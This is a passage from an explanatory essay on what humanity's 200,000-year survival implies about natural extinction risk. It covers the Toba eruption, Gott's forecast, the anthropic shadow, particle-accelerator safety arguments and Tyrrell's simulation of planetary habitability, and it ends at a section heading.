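Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by changing the calculation. Instead of the chance that a species survives for t years, they use the chance that it does so given that it lasts long enough to study its own past. They then try four assumptions about how long that takes:

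- A single lucky step, equally probable in every year, such as a mutation that makes language possible.
- A single step that becomes more probable with time, perhaps because the population is growing.
- Several steps that must happen in order, each at a random time.
- A fixed period with no element of chance.

With a single lucky step, the correction is small however improbable the step is. As the expected wait for it grows, the likelihood approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt). At the ceiling of 1 in 14,000, this is about fifteen times the uncorrected likelihood, but e^(−μt) falls so fast that a slightly higher rate cancels the increase, and the ceiling only moves to about 1 in 12,000. The ceiling of 1 in 87,000 moves to roughly 1 in 52,000.

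The correction stays small because a species in a dangerous world can produce scientists only if it does so early. Suppose the lucky step needed to produce them takes a million years on average, while extinction usually comes within about a thousand. Nearly every such species dies out before taking the step. The few that take it do so unusually early, so their scientists typically look back on about a thousand years of history. Scientists who look back on 200,000 years probably do not live in so dangerous a world.

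The models with a rising chance or several steps behave the same way if the chance rises gently or the steps are few. With two steps and the same rates, the typical record is still only about 2,000 years long. The correction becomes large when the chance rises steeply or there are many steps, because early success is then almost impossible. In the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, making a 200,000-year record typical at the ceiling rate of 1 in 14,000 requires a chance that rises with roughly the fourteenth power of time, or sixteen separate steps. Under either assumption, scientists have less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

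The extreme case is a fixed period, where every species like ours needs exactly τ years to produce scientists. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 190,000 years, a 200,000-year record provides only 10,000 years of evidence. If τ equals t, the likelihood is 1 for every rate, and the record contains no information about the risk. Since no species produces scientists sooner, scientists in dangerous and safe worlds would look back on equally long histories.

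Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that humans did not have to take a fixed time to develop science. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who explains our existence by such luck should also allow for the possibility of developing science early by luck. They also point out that signs of modern behaviour such as artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years between human groups suggests that the timing was not fixed.

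This evidence is suggestive, but making art is a long way from dating fossils. Farming, which everywhere came before science, began independently in several regions within some thousands of years of the end of the last ice age, which looks more like a common timetable. Even so, a delay that depended on the climate would not be the same for every possible species like ours, which is what the fixed-period model requires. (Thomas argues that the whole correction is unnecessary.)

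### Other species and other disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check their upper limit on natural extinction risk against evidence that does not depend on humanity's own survival. If the limit is right, similar species should not die out much faster than it allows, and disasters that could kill everyone should be rarer still. Observation selection effects matter less here, because the extinction of another mammal species millions of years ago had little to do with whether humans would later study fossils.

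Mammal species die out slowly enough to fit the main result. The paper's highest estimate is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Another estimate from fossils is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million a year. Both are far below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, but the higher one is above 1 in 870,000. At the higher estimated rate, a lineage would have only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting two million years. Either the human line has been safer than a typical mammal, the estimate is too high, or our ancestors were somewhat lucky.

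Our closest relatives died out sooner than most mammals. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) left fossils covering about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. A median of 620,000 years implies a constant extinction rate of about 1 in 890,000 a year, which only just satisfies the strictest bound. Our species may have caused some of these extinctions, in which case this rate overstates the natural risk.

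Most large natural disasters are much rarer than the ceiling:

| Event | Average interval |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km of material | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, on rival estimates |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Supernova | 100 million years |
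| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Large eruptions may be an exception. Their estimated rate of one every 17,000 years is slightly below the loosest ceiling of 1 in 14,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it is above it. The rate is well above 1 in 87,000. If the estimate is right, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so most of them cannot come close to killing everyone. The same may be true of asteroids a kilometre across, which some researchers place below the threshold for a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years.

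The record of mass extinctions also suggests that natural risk is low. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years. Including smaller ones brings the total to eighteen, or about one every 30 million years. Counts like these miss any hazard that leaves no trace in rocks or fossils.

### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

The best-known disaster that humanity may have narrowly survived is the eruption of Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. It was probably the largest eruption of the past 2.6 million years. In SciTechDaily's *74,000 Years Ago, One of Earth's Largest Supervolcanoes Erupted*, an archaeologist explains the Toba catastrophe hypothesis, which holds that the eruption cooled the globe for up to six years and left fewer than 10,000 people alive. The genes of people living today suggest that the human population once shrank sharply, but scientists disagree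 about when and why.

In 2019 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubted the hypothesis that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humanity, because people at sites in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. They conceded that this did not rule out a brief catastrophe with a fast recovery. Climate records that average over decades could easily miss one.

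Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) largely fill this gap for eastern Africa in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*. They studied mud from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. Each dry season, winds and cooler air stir up nutrients, and algae called diatoms bloom and leave a pale layer. A dark layer forms in the wetter months. The mud contains a 0.3-millimetre band of volcanic glass from Toba, so researchers can trace what happened in the lake season by season after the ash fell.

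In the first main dry season after the eruption, the lake laid down a pale layer that was unusually thick for that period, which indicates cooling and deep mixing. The next dark layer was thin, which suggests poor rains. By the third year the lake had largely recovered. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought lasted less than two years and that the region cooled by at most about 0.5°C on their best estimate, and certainly by no more than 1°C. The temperature figures depend on the assumption that the chemical signals in the mud grow roughly in proportion to the cooling. The duration depends less on this assumption because it comes from counting layers.

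They think Toba is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa. They make an exception for places under thick ash, such as parts of India, where the eruption may have damaged food supplies. But *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people did not disappear from the region as a whole.

Not everyone accepts that the effects were mild. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have caused a local extinction there. But the gap may have begun thousands of years before the eruption, and the loss of one region's people is very different from the loss of the species. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity*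 argues from a core of seabed sediment that the main phase probably consisted of six eruptions over about 10,000 years, rather than a single great one.

The story that a supervolcano nearly wiped out humanity is still popular, though much of the evidence for it has not held up. Polsat News' *Erupcja superwulkanu prawie zgładziła ludzkość. Przetrwało mniej niż tysiąc osób* (2026) states in its headline that fewer than a thousand people survived, but the article describes the damage as uneven and gives no support for that number.

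Even if Toba had been much deadlier, it would barely change the upper limit on natural extinction risk. If an eruption of this size happens once in 2.6 million years and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, it adds about 1 in 5 million to the yearly risk of extinction. One event is a poor basis for estimating frequency, but such eruptions would have to be many times more frequent to affect the limit much. Toba matters more to people who see human history as a series of miraculous escapes, because it is their best example and surviving it now looks much less miraculous.

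### Why humans are hard to wipe out

A low extinction rate must still have a cause. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention three traits that tend to protect a species and are unusually pronounced in humans: a wide geographic range, a large population and a varied diet. These traits are a better answer than providence to Yudkowsky's question about who or what prohibits a disaster, because biologists can check whether species with them last longer.

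A wide range means that a drought or an ash fall in one region leaves people alive elsewhere. A large population can lose most of its members and still have enough left to recover. A species with a varied diet can switch to other foods when its usual food fails.

A site in north-western Ethiopia called Shinfa-Metema 1 seems to show such a switch. According to Polsat News, the anthropologist John Kappelman found that after Toba's ash fell and the climate turned dry, the share of fish in the local diet rose from 14 to 52 per cent. As rivers shrank into separate pools, fish became easier to catch, and when one pool ran out people moved on to the next. The site shows that a group coped with the kind of shock that might have killed a more specialised animal, though it cannot show how many people died.

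Humans also have large bodies and long generations, traits that sometimes go with a higher risk of extinction. The protective traits work only against certain hazards. Living on every continent helps little against something that strikes all of them at once, and a varied diet helps little if a darkened sky stops most plants from growing.

### Gott's forecast from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott starts from the same 200,000 years but draws a different inference. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of how long it would stand and saw no reason to think that he had come at a special moment in its history, so there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. At the beginning of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its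 past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He therefore told a friend that there was an even chance that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott (1993) applied this reasoning to humanity. If the present is not a special time, there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls in the middle 95 per cent of our species' history. If it does, our future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as our past, which for a species 200,000 years old means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

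The range looks reasonable. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) gets a similar range, 50,000 to 7.4 million years, by treating humans as a typical mammal species with an average lifespan of two million years. He finds the resemblance sobering and recommends a self-supporting colony on Mars as soon as possible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's age only to rule out high extinction rates. If they already knew the rate and it was constant, they could learn nothing more about the future from the age. Gott derives his forecast from the age itself, arguing that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

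Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows how much the two inferences differ. Suppose an atom has spent 15 minutes in an unstable state that lasts 20 minutes on average. Its past makes no difference to its future, so the chance that it lasts another hour is e^(−3), or 5 per cent, whereas Gott's rule gives 20 per cent. The rule also gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

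Caves argues that Gott knew the wall's age but mistakenly reasoned as if he didn't. Had he not known it, he could fairly have said that the wall had an even chance of being in the middle half of its life. Learning that something has lasted eight years rules out any total lifespan shorter than that, but otherwise leaves a person's earlier expectations unchanged. A forecast therefore has to come from those expectations, and a general principle about not being special cannot replace them.

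On this analysis, Gott's rule amounts to assuming that the hazard rate is always 1 divided by the present age. For humanity that is 1 in 200,000 a year now, and it would fall to 1 in 400,000 once the species was twice as old. The present figure is below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, so the two arguments give compatible numbers. But the survival record does not show that the danger falls with age in this way.

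Gott replies with successful predictions. Of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper came out, 295 left office within the range his formula gave, 17 did not, and one case was still open when he last counted. Caves thinks such successes are too easy to achieve, because the ranges are enormous. He prefers to examine what the rule implies about very long futures, such as the 5 per cent chance it gives the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, of still publishing more than 2,300 years later.

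Gott accepts that actual data on lifespans, where they exist, give better predictions than his formula. He also would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last. He defends applying it to humanity on the grounds that nobody has lifespan data for intelligent species. That is true, but data on mammals, hominins and asteroid impacts do exist, and they are a better starting point than humanity's age alone.

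### The hazards it covers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their ceiling applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Asteroid impacts meet this condition, since human development has not made them more likely. Other natural hazards are harder to classify. Modern travel could spread a disease that would once have wiped out only a single isolated group, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

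The record is still useful in such mixed cases. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. Modern conditions would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors on the loosest ceiling, and at least 870 times as dangerous on the strictest. The claim could still be true, but most of the danger would then come from the way people live now. The ceiling does not apply to nuclear weapons and other human inventions, because they did not exist for almost all of those 200,000 years.

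## The view that survivors cannot read the risk from their own survival

Observers will find no catastrophe in their past that would have prevented their existence, whether their planet is dangerous or safe. People who hold this view conclude that the absence of such catastrophes from our past gives us no reason to think they are rare.

Tegmark and Bostrom argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not seem to rule out a universe in which something sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years or so and our planet has been extremely lucky. At that rate, the chance of a given planet lasting 4 billion years is e^(−400,000), so the universe would have to be unimaginably large for even one to survive that long. But the inhabitants of such a planet would look back on a past like ours, and their prospects would be bleak.

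This view directly challenges the upper limit on natural extinction risk estimated from the age of our species, because if humans had died out early, nobody would be here to make the estimate.

The idea came from cosmology. The physicist Brandon Carter named the anthropic principle in 1974, and Bostrom developed a general theory of observation selection effects in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The astronomer Milan Ćirković then applied the idea to the history of catastrophes on Earth.

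### An asteroid of the right size

About 65 million years ago an asteroid or comet between 10 and 20 kilometres across struck Chicxulub in Mexico, and most of the dinosaurs died out. A much smaller one might have let them survive, and a much larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans too. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who think complex life is very uncommon in the universe, believe that catastrophes on Earth were mild enough to spare life but severe enough to make room for new kinds of animal, and that few other planets would be so fortunate.

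Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, objected that any intelligent species would find a suitable series of catastrophes in its own past, because otherwise it would not exist. Earth's history is therefore a poor guide to what happens on an average planet. He also argued that we can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow even though we cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

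The bias could also make large extinctions seem more common than they are. If intelligent life needs a few of them before it can evolve, observers will find them in their past even if such events are uncommon elsewhere. Ćirković mentions this only in a footnote, and he and later writers have concentrated on the possibility that the past looks too safe.

### The probability that it happened, given survivors

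To measure the bias, Ćirković built a simple model, which reappears in Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. During some period of the past, a catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humans survive it with probability Q. There are three possible histories:

- No catastrophe happens, with probability 1 − P.
- A catastrophe happens and humans survive it, with probability PQ.
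- A catastrophe happens and nobody survives, with probability P(1 − Q).

Anyone who looks back must be in one of the two histories with survivors, which have a combined probability of 1 − P + PQ. The catastrophe happened in only one of them. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it happened, given that there are survivors, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, with an even chance of happening in a million years and a one in ten chance of leaving human survivors. Then P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Of 2,000 planets like ours, about 1,000 would have no eruption. The other 1,000 would have one, and people would survive on about 100 of them. That leaves about 1,100 planets with people, and only about 100 of these have an eruption in their past.

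The true chance of an eruption is one in two, but survivors find an eruption in their past only one time in eleven. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5.5, which Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter. He and his co-authors take it to mean that the real danger is 5.5 times what people would estimate from their past, though Thomas argues that this misreads the figure.

The factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it depends mostly on how deadly the catastrophe is:

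| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Factor if P is 1 in 2 | Factor if P is 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 in 10 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500.5 | 990 |

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. If nobody could survive a kind of event, no observer will ever find one in the past, whether its probability was 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of the probability of such events that rely only on history.

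The bias almost disappears when survival is likely, as it may have been for the Toba eruption. The 2010 paper repeats the suggestion that the eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would make a one in ten chance of survival plausible. But lake mud in eastern Africa and archaeological sites in South Africa and India suggest that people survived it fairly well. If humans would survive such eruptions nine times in ten, the past record understates their frequency by only about 6 per cent. This example illustrates the formula but does not measure the danger from volcanoes.

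### Several catastrophes in a row

Ćirković and colleagues extend the model to N periods, each with the same P and Q. The probability that a planet has exactly k catastrophes and still has survivors is

C(N, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(N − k) × Q^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of N. Adding this up for every possible k gives (1 − P + PQ)^N, the chance that anyone is left at the end.

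Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. After four periods, people survive on about 9 per cent of planets. Only about 6 per cent of all planets have had no eruption, but the share is 68 per cent among planets that still have people. Most surviving populations in this very dangerous universe would therefore find no eruption of this kind in their past.

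A record with no eruptions also gives no information about how deadly one would be (Q). Someone who starts out treating every value of Q as equally probable should still do so after finding no past eruptions, because people have not had to survive one. Finding two past eruptions would make the highest values of Q less probable. A near miss can therefore suggest that a hazard is less deadly, but more frequent, than previously thought.

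### The shadow over the recent past

Ćirković and colleagues use the term *anthropic shadow* for the catastrophes that observers could not find in their own past. A more recent event can fall in the shadow even if it is less severe, because life would have had less time to recover. After an enormous impact 2 billion years ago, life might recover in time for intelligent animals to evolve by now. After the same impact a million years ago, it would not have had time, since recovery from a mass extinction seems to take tens of millions of years.

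An asteroid 100 kilometres across cannot have hit the Earth in the past million years, because we would not be here if it had. Ćirković and colleagues say the same of the past 545 million years. The absence of a crater from such an impact is therefore no evidence that asteroids of that size are rare.

Their chart of known craters by size and age has an empty corner where large recent craters would be. They think this gap may illustrate the shadow, but it is weak evidence. One contributor to *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the original pattern depended on two large old craters, then replotted the data and found only a faint sign of the effect. Large impacts have also become rarer since their peak about 3.9 billion years ago, because the objects that caused that peak are no longer in orbit. That decline, or chance, could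 explain the empty corner without any selection of observers.

This does not count much against the theory, because the strongest effect concerns events that leave no observers. No chart of Earth's craters could include such events, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### When there is evidence from elsewhere

The shadow matters most for hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain, and which people study mainly through traces on Earth. Many natural hazards fail the last condition:

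- Astronomers look for asteroids directly with telescopes. Ćirković and colleagues accept that these searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger, although a population of very dark objects might still escape notice.
- Astronomers can count supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have harmed us.
- The number of stars near the Sun and their typical masses give some idea of how often a black hole or a passing star might disrupt the solar system.

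The Moon preserves craters well because it has very little erosion, but geologists cannot date enough of them precisely to check the frequency of impacts. Most of the large ones also come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Other planetary systems may eventually help more. The nearby star Tau Ceti appears to have around ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as the Sun, although Ćirković notes that it seems to be about twice as old. A planet there would probably suffer far more impacts than the Earth does.

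Supervolcanoes are harder to check, because nobody can observe eruptions on many planets like ours. Ćirković and colleagues call them perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe originating on Earth, and cite the suggestion that volcanism caused the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 251 million years ago. The bias is most plausible here, but its size depends on how many people would survive a large eruption, a question for climate science and archaeology.

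### Could a particle accelerator destroy the Earth?

Physicists have used past survival as an argument for the safety of a real machine. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the world. The laboratory asked a group of physicists to look into it, and they considered three possibilities:

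- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a collision made a small bubble of a more stable vacuum, the bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **A black hole.** A microscopic black hole might sink into the Earth and swallow it.
- **A strangelet.** This is a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself.

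The main reply was the cosmic-ray argument, described in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the law of such cases. Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space at enormous speeds and collide with everything in the galaxy. According to the argument, these collisions resemble those in an accelerator, and the Moon has survived countless such collisions, so accelerators must be safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had made a similar argument about vacuum decay in 1983, based on the fact that the Earth and the Moon have survived for about 4.5 billion years.

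The argument combines two claims. The first is that nature produces dangerous collisions much more often than any accelerator could, and Ćirković and colleagues think Hut and Rees were completely justified in claiming this. The second, that natural collisions hardly ever cause a disaster, is subject to an observation selection effect. If natural disasters have a probability of 10^−50 a year, an accelerator that increases the risk tenfold makes no practical difference. But if nature destroys a typical planet every 10,000 years, an accelerator with only a thousandth of that risk would have a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth each year. On this view, we cannot tell from Earth's survival which is true, because we would be on a surviving planet either way.

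The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's in some cases. If a strangelet had turned the Moon into strange matter long ago, people might still be here to notice. But a vacuum decay bubble that destroyed the Moon would reach the Earth little more than a second later. Ćirković and colleagues therefore reject both the Earth and the Moon as evidence about vacuum decay, and they criticise a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider for using the age of the solar system as such evidence.

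Even for strangelets, the Moon's survival is less reassuring than it sounds, for reasons unrelated to observers. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, shows in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) how much the estimated risk depends on physical assumptions. One group's figures for the maximum risk from ten years of RHIC operation ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10,000. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* discusses the worst case, in which every strangelet that a cosmic ray makes on the Moon breaks up before it can do damage, but every one that RHIC makes survives. The Moon would then be safe however dangerous the accelerator was. Physicists who wanted a stronger argument turned to the stars, which would look different if strange matter often consumed them.

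### Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted an upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes that did not depend on Earth's survival. They used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. They reasoned that if catastrophes were very frequent, nearly all observers would live on those earlier planets, and we would be unlikely to live on one that formed as late as Earth.

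Suppose catastrophes strike a region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that the region escapes for t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is a billion years, a region has about a 1 in 55 chance of lasting 4 billion years after the Big Bang, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting 9.1 billion. Other things being equal, planets that formed at the earlier date would therefore be about 164 times as likely to survive long enough to have observers.

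Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ) for different values of τ. They then calculated how often an observer would be on a planet that formed as late as ours or later. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because on their assumptions this affects early and late planets equally.

| Average time between catastrophes | Chance that an observer's planet formed as late as Earth |
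| --- | --- |
| 2.5 billion years | 5% |
| 1.6 billion years | 1% |
| 1.1 billion years | 0.1% |

On this basis they concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes occur on average at most about once every billion years. They also accepted the Brookhaven report's claim that nature would trigger them at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator. Together, these figures put the risk from accelerators at no more than 1 in a trillion a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

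This limit is more than a thousand times stricter than the strictest limit derived from the age of our species, but it applies only to events that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. It does not cover a nuclear war, or a plague or eruption that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

### Kent's objection

Kent replied in a short note, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate after that, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years after it forms is the same whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would reduce the number of observers on early-forming and late-forming planets in the same proportion, so the date of the Earth's formation would give no information about how frequent catastrophes are.

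The factor e^(−t/τ) is correct only if the catastrophe can act on a region before a planet forms there. A black hole or strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby, and a gamma-ray burst cannot sterilise a planet that has no life yet. Vacuum decay could meet the condition, because a bubble that swept through a region would prevent planets from forming there later.

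Kent later withdrew the note, but its objection is still valid, and it led Tegmark and Bostrom to revise their paper in December 2005, where they thanked him for spotting loopholes. The revision uses the Earth's late formation only for vacuum decay. For most other hazards it uses the ages of planets and stars, which are good evidence because the destruction of a distant planet would not have stopped us from existing. Tegmark and Bostrom kept the limit of one sterilising event per billion years, but their original derivation does not support it for most of the hazards on their list.

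Kent had two other complaints, which apply even if the billion-year limit is correct. The Brookhaven physicists had admitted that, on very cautious assumptions, nature might trigger disasters only ten times as often as an accelerator, not a thousand times. This would raise the maximum risk from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 billion a year. Tegmark and Bostrom could dismiss those assumptions only if the chance of their being true was far smaller than 1 in a trillion, and Kent found no good argument for that.

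Kent also denied that a risk of 1 in a trillion a year is clearly small enough. With 6 billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 0.006 deaths a year, or 0.06 if the accelerator runs for ten years. Kent thought this was far out of line with established policy on radiation, and the figure leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The revised paper still calls the risk reassuringly small. Better astronomy would not settle this part of the disagreement, which is about how much danger some people may impose on everyone else.

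### A hundred thousand planets

The Earth's climate is a good case for asking how a planet could be lucky for billions of years. The Sun is now about 30 per cent brighter than when the Earth was young, yet there seems to have been liquid water somewhere on the surface for 3 or 4 billion years. If the rates at which carbon enters and leaves the oceans and atmosphere stayed 25 per cent out of balance, the oceans could freeze within a few million years or boil away within a few tens of millions.

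Most Earth scientists think natural feedbacks have kept Earth's temperature stable. For instance, warmth may speed up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. Others suggest that observers would find a stable past even if stability were mostly luck. Our galaxy alone has billions of small rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars, and a few might keep a stable temperature by chance.

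*Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell, 2020) tested both ideas by simulating 100,000 planets. Each planet had a random set of feedbacks, so that it tended to warm up at some temperatures and cool down at others. Some planets had a comfortable temperature to which they returned after a disturbance. Others had a point beyond which they kept heating or cooling. Each planet also had a gradual trend towards warming or cooling, such as the warming caused by a brightening star.

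He then simulated each planet 100 times, each time with a new starting temperature and new random shocks, which stood for events such as eruptions and impacts. A full run of 3 billion years had on average 12,000 small shocks, 220 medium ones and two or three large ones. The large shocks typically changed the temperature by about 32°C. A run counted as a success if the planet stayed between −10 and 60°C throughout.

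Only 1.45 per cent of the 10 million runs succeeded. The successes were more concentrated on certain planets than they would be if only luck mattered, but less concentrated than if every planet either always succeeded or always failed. The first and last rows below show these two extremes with the same number of successful runs.

| | Planets that succeeded at least once | Planets that succeeded all 100 times |
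| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck alone | about 77,000 | 0 |
| Tyrrell's simulation | 8,710 | 1 |
| Feedbacks alone | 1,450 | 1,450 |

Tyrrell also ran a few planets 1,000 times each, with milder shocks and no gradual trend. One with no feedbacks failed every time, and one with ideal feedbacks succeeded every time. Luck alone was therefore not enough over 3 billion years, but most of the random planets that succeeded had feedbacks that helped unreliably. According to Eos, a magazine about Earth and space science, more than half of them succeeded in fewer than 10 of their 100 runs.

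The inhabitants of any successful planet would find 3 billion years of tolerable temperatures in their past, whether they lived on the one planet that never failed or on one that failed 99 times out of 100. Geologists on the second planet might easily conclude that their planet had an excellent natural thermostat. They would have some chance of noticing the problem if they found traces of close calls. Earth has a few, including traces of the "snowball" episodes, when ice may have covered nearly the whole planet.

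Their past would still be some evidence. A planet that succeeded once had a 39 per cent chance of succeeding again when the same 3 billion years were rerun with different shocks, about 27 times the chance for a planet picked at random. So survivors in this simulation would be right to think that their planet was more stable than most, but not that its survival had been assured. The 39 per cent figure is not a forecast for the planet's next 3 billion years.

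The main weakness of the simulation is that Tyrrell built both feedbacks and luck into it. David Waltham, an Earth scientist who has argued that luck was important, told Eos that the mixed result was therefore somewhat inevitable and shows only that the idea can work in principle. Tyrrell varied his assumptions in 37 ways, including the size of the shocks and the time needed for intelligence to evolve. The share of planets that succeeded changed a great deal, but every version gave a result between the two extremes. The mixture is therefore more believable than any particular number, including the 39 per cent.

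Tyrrell says in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that he ran the simulation partly because a meeting of mostly Earth scientists had rejected his suggestion that chance might be involved. He says astronomers take observation selection effects for granted, while Earth scientists almost never mention them.

### If our luck has left us fragile

A lucky past may also mean that people can do more damage than they expect. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, calls this "anthropic fragility". If the Earth has escaped a sterilising catastrophe for longer than was likely, the catastrophe may be overdue, and a fairly small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts a stretched balloon. He is particularly worried about runaway global warming.

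Turchin estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow reduces the Earth's remaining habitable period by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. His worry about human action depends on the Earth being one of the lucky planets rather than one of the stable ones. The shadow explains why we might not be able to tell which kind it is, but it is not evidence that the climate is close to such a limit. Scientists have to study the climate itself to find out whether it is.

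## The view that survival is ordinary evidence

If a coin lands tails a thousand times in a row, it is almost certainly weighted towards tails. Thomas argues that people can learn from humanity's survival in the same way, and that the anthropic shadow doesn't change what they should conclude. He agrees that nobody could find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented their existence. But what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and he thinks it doesn't matter that they could not easily have had different evidence.

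### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas extends the model that Ćirković and colleagues used for past catastrophes. P is now the chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation, and Q is still the chance that people survive one. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large. He knows Q and wants to estimate P. He learns from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that none killed everybody.

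Thomas thinks Jack should become confident that P is close to f. He makes three claims:

- Survival alone favours a low P, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now.
- If Jack takes survival for granted, the frequency he observes favours a P higher than f, because survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions.
- These two effects cancel, so the whole record favours a P close to f.

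The third claim follows from the earlier formula for exactly k catastrophes with survivors, here over n generations:

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

Without the final Q^k, this is the formula for the probability of getting k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. Since Q^k does not contain P, it multiplies the likelihood of every possible P by the same amount, and Jack can ignore it when he compares those likelihoods.

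Suppose people survive one eruption in ten, and Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations, so f is 1/11. He wants to compare a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Which P it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fatal eruption in 22 generations | 2 in a million | 15% | 1/11, by about 79,000 to one |
| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by about 15 to one |
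| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by about 5,200 to one |

Once Jack takes survival for granted, his two eruptions favour the higher figure, but survival itself favours the lower one far more strongly. Getting two heads in 22 tosses also favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by about 5,200 to one.

If every eruption is fatal, Jack is bound to find a record with no eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in such a record, but Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be a little too low, but so would an estimate of zero for the chance of heads after the coin landed tails a thousand times, even though nobody's existence depended on the coin.

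### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

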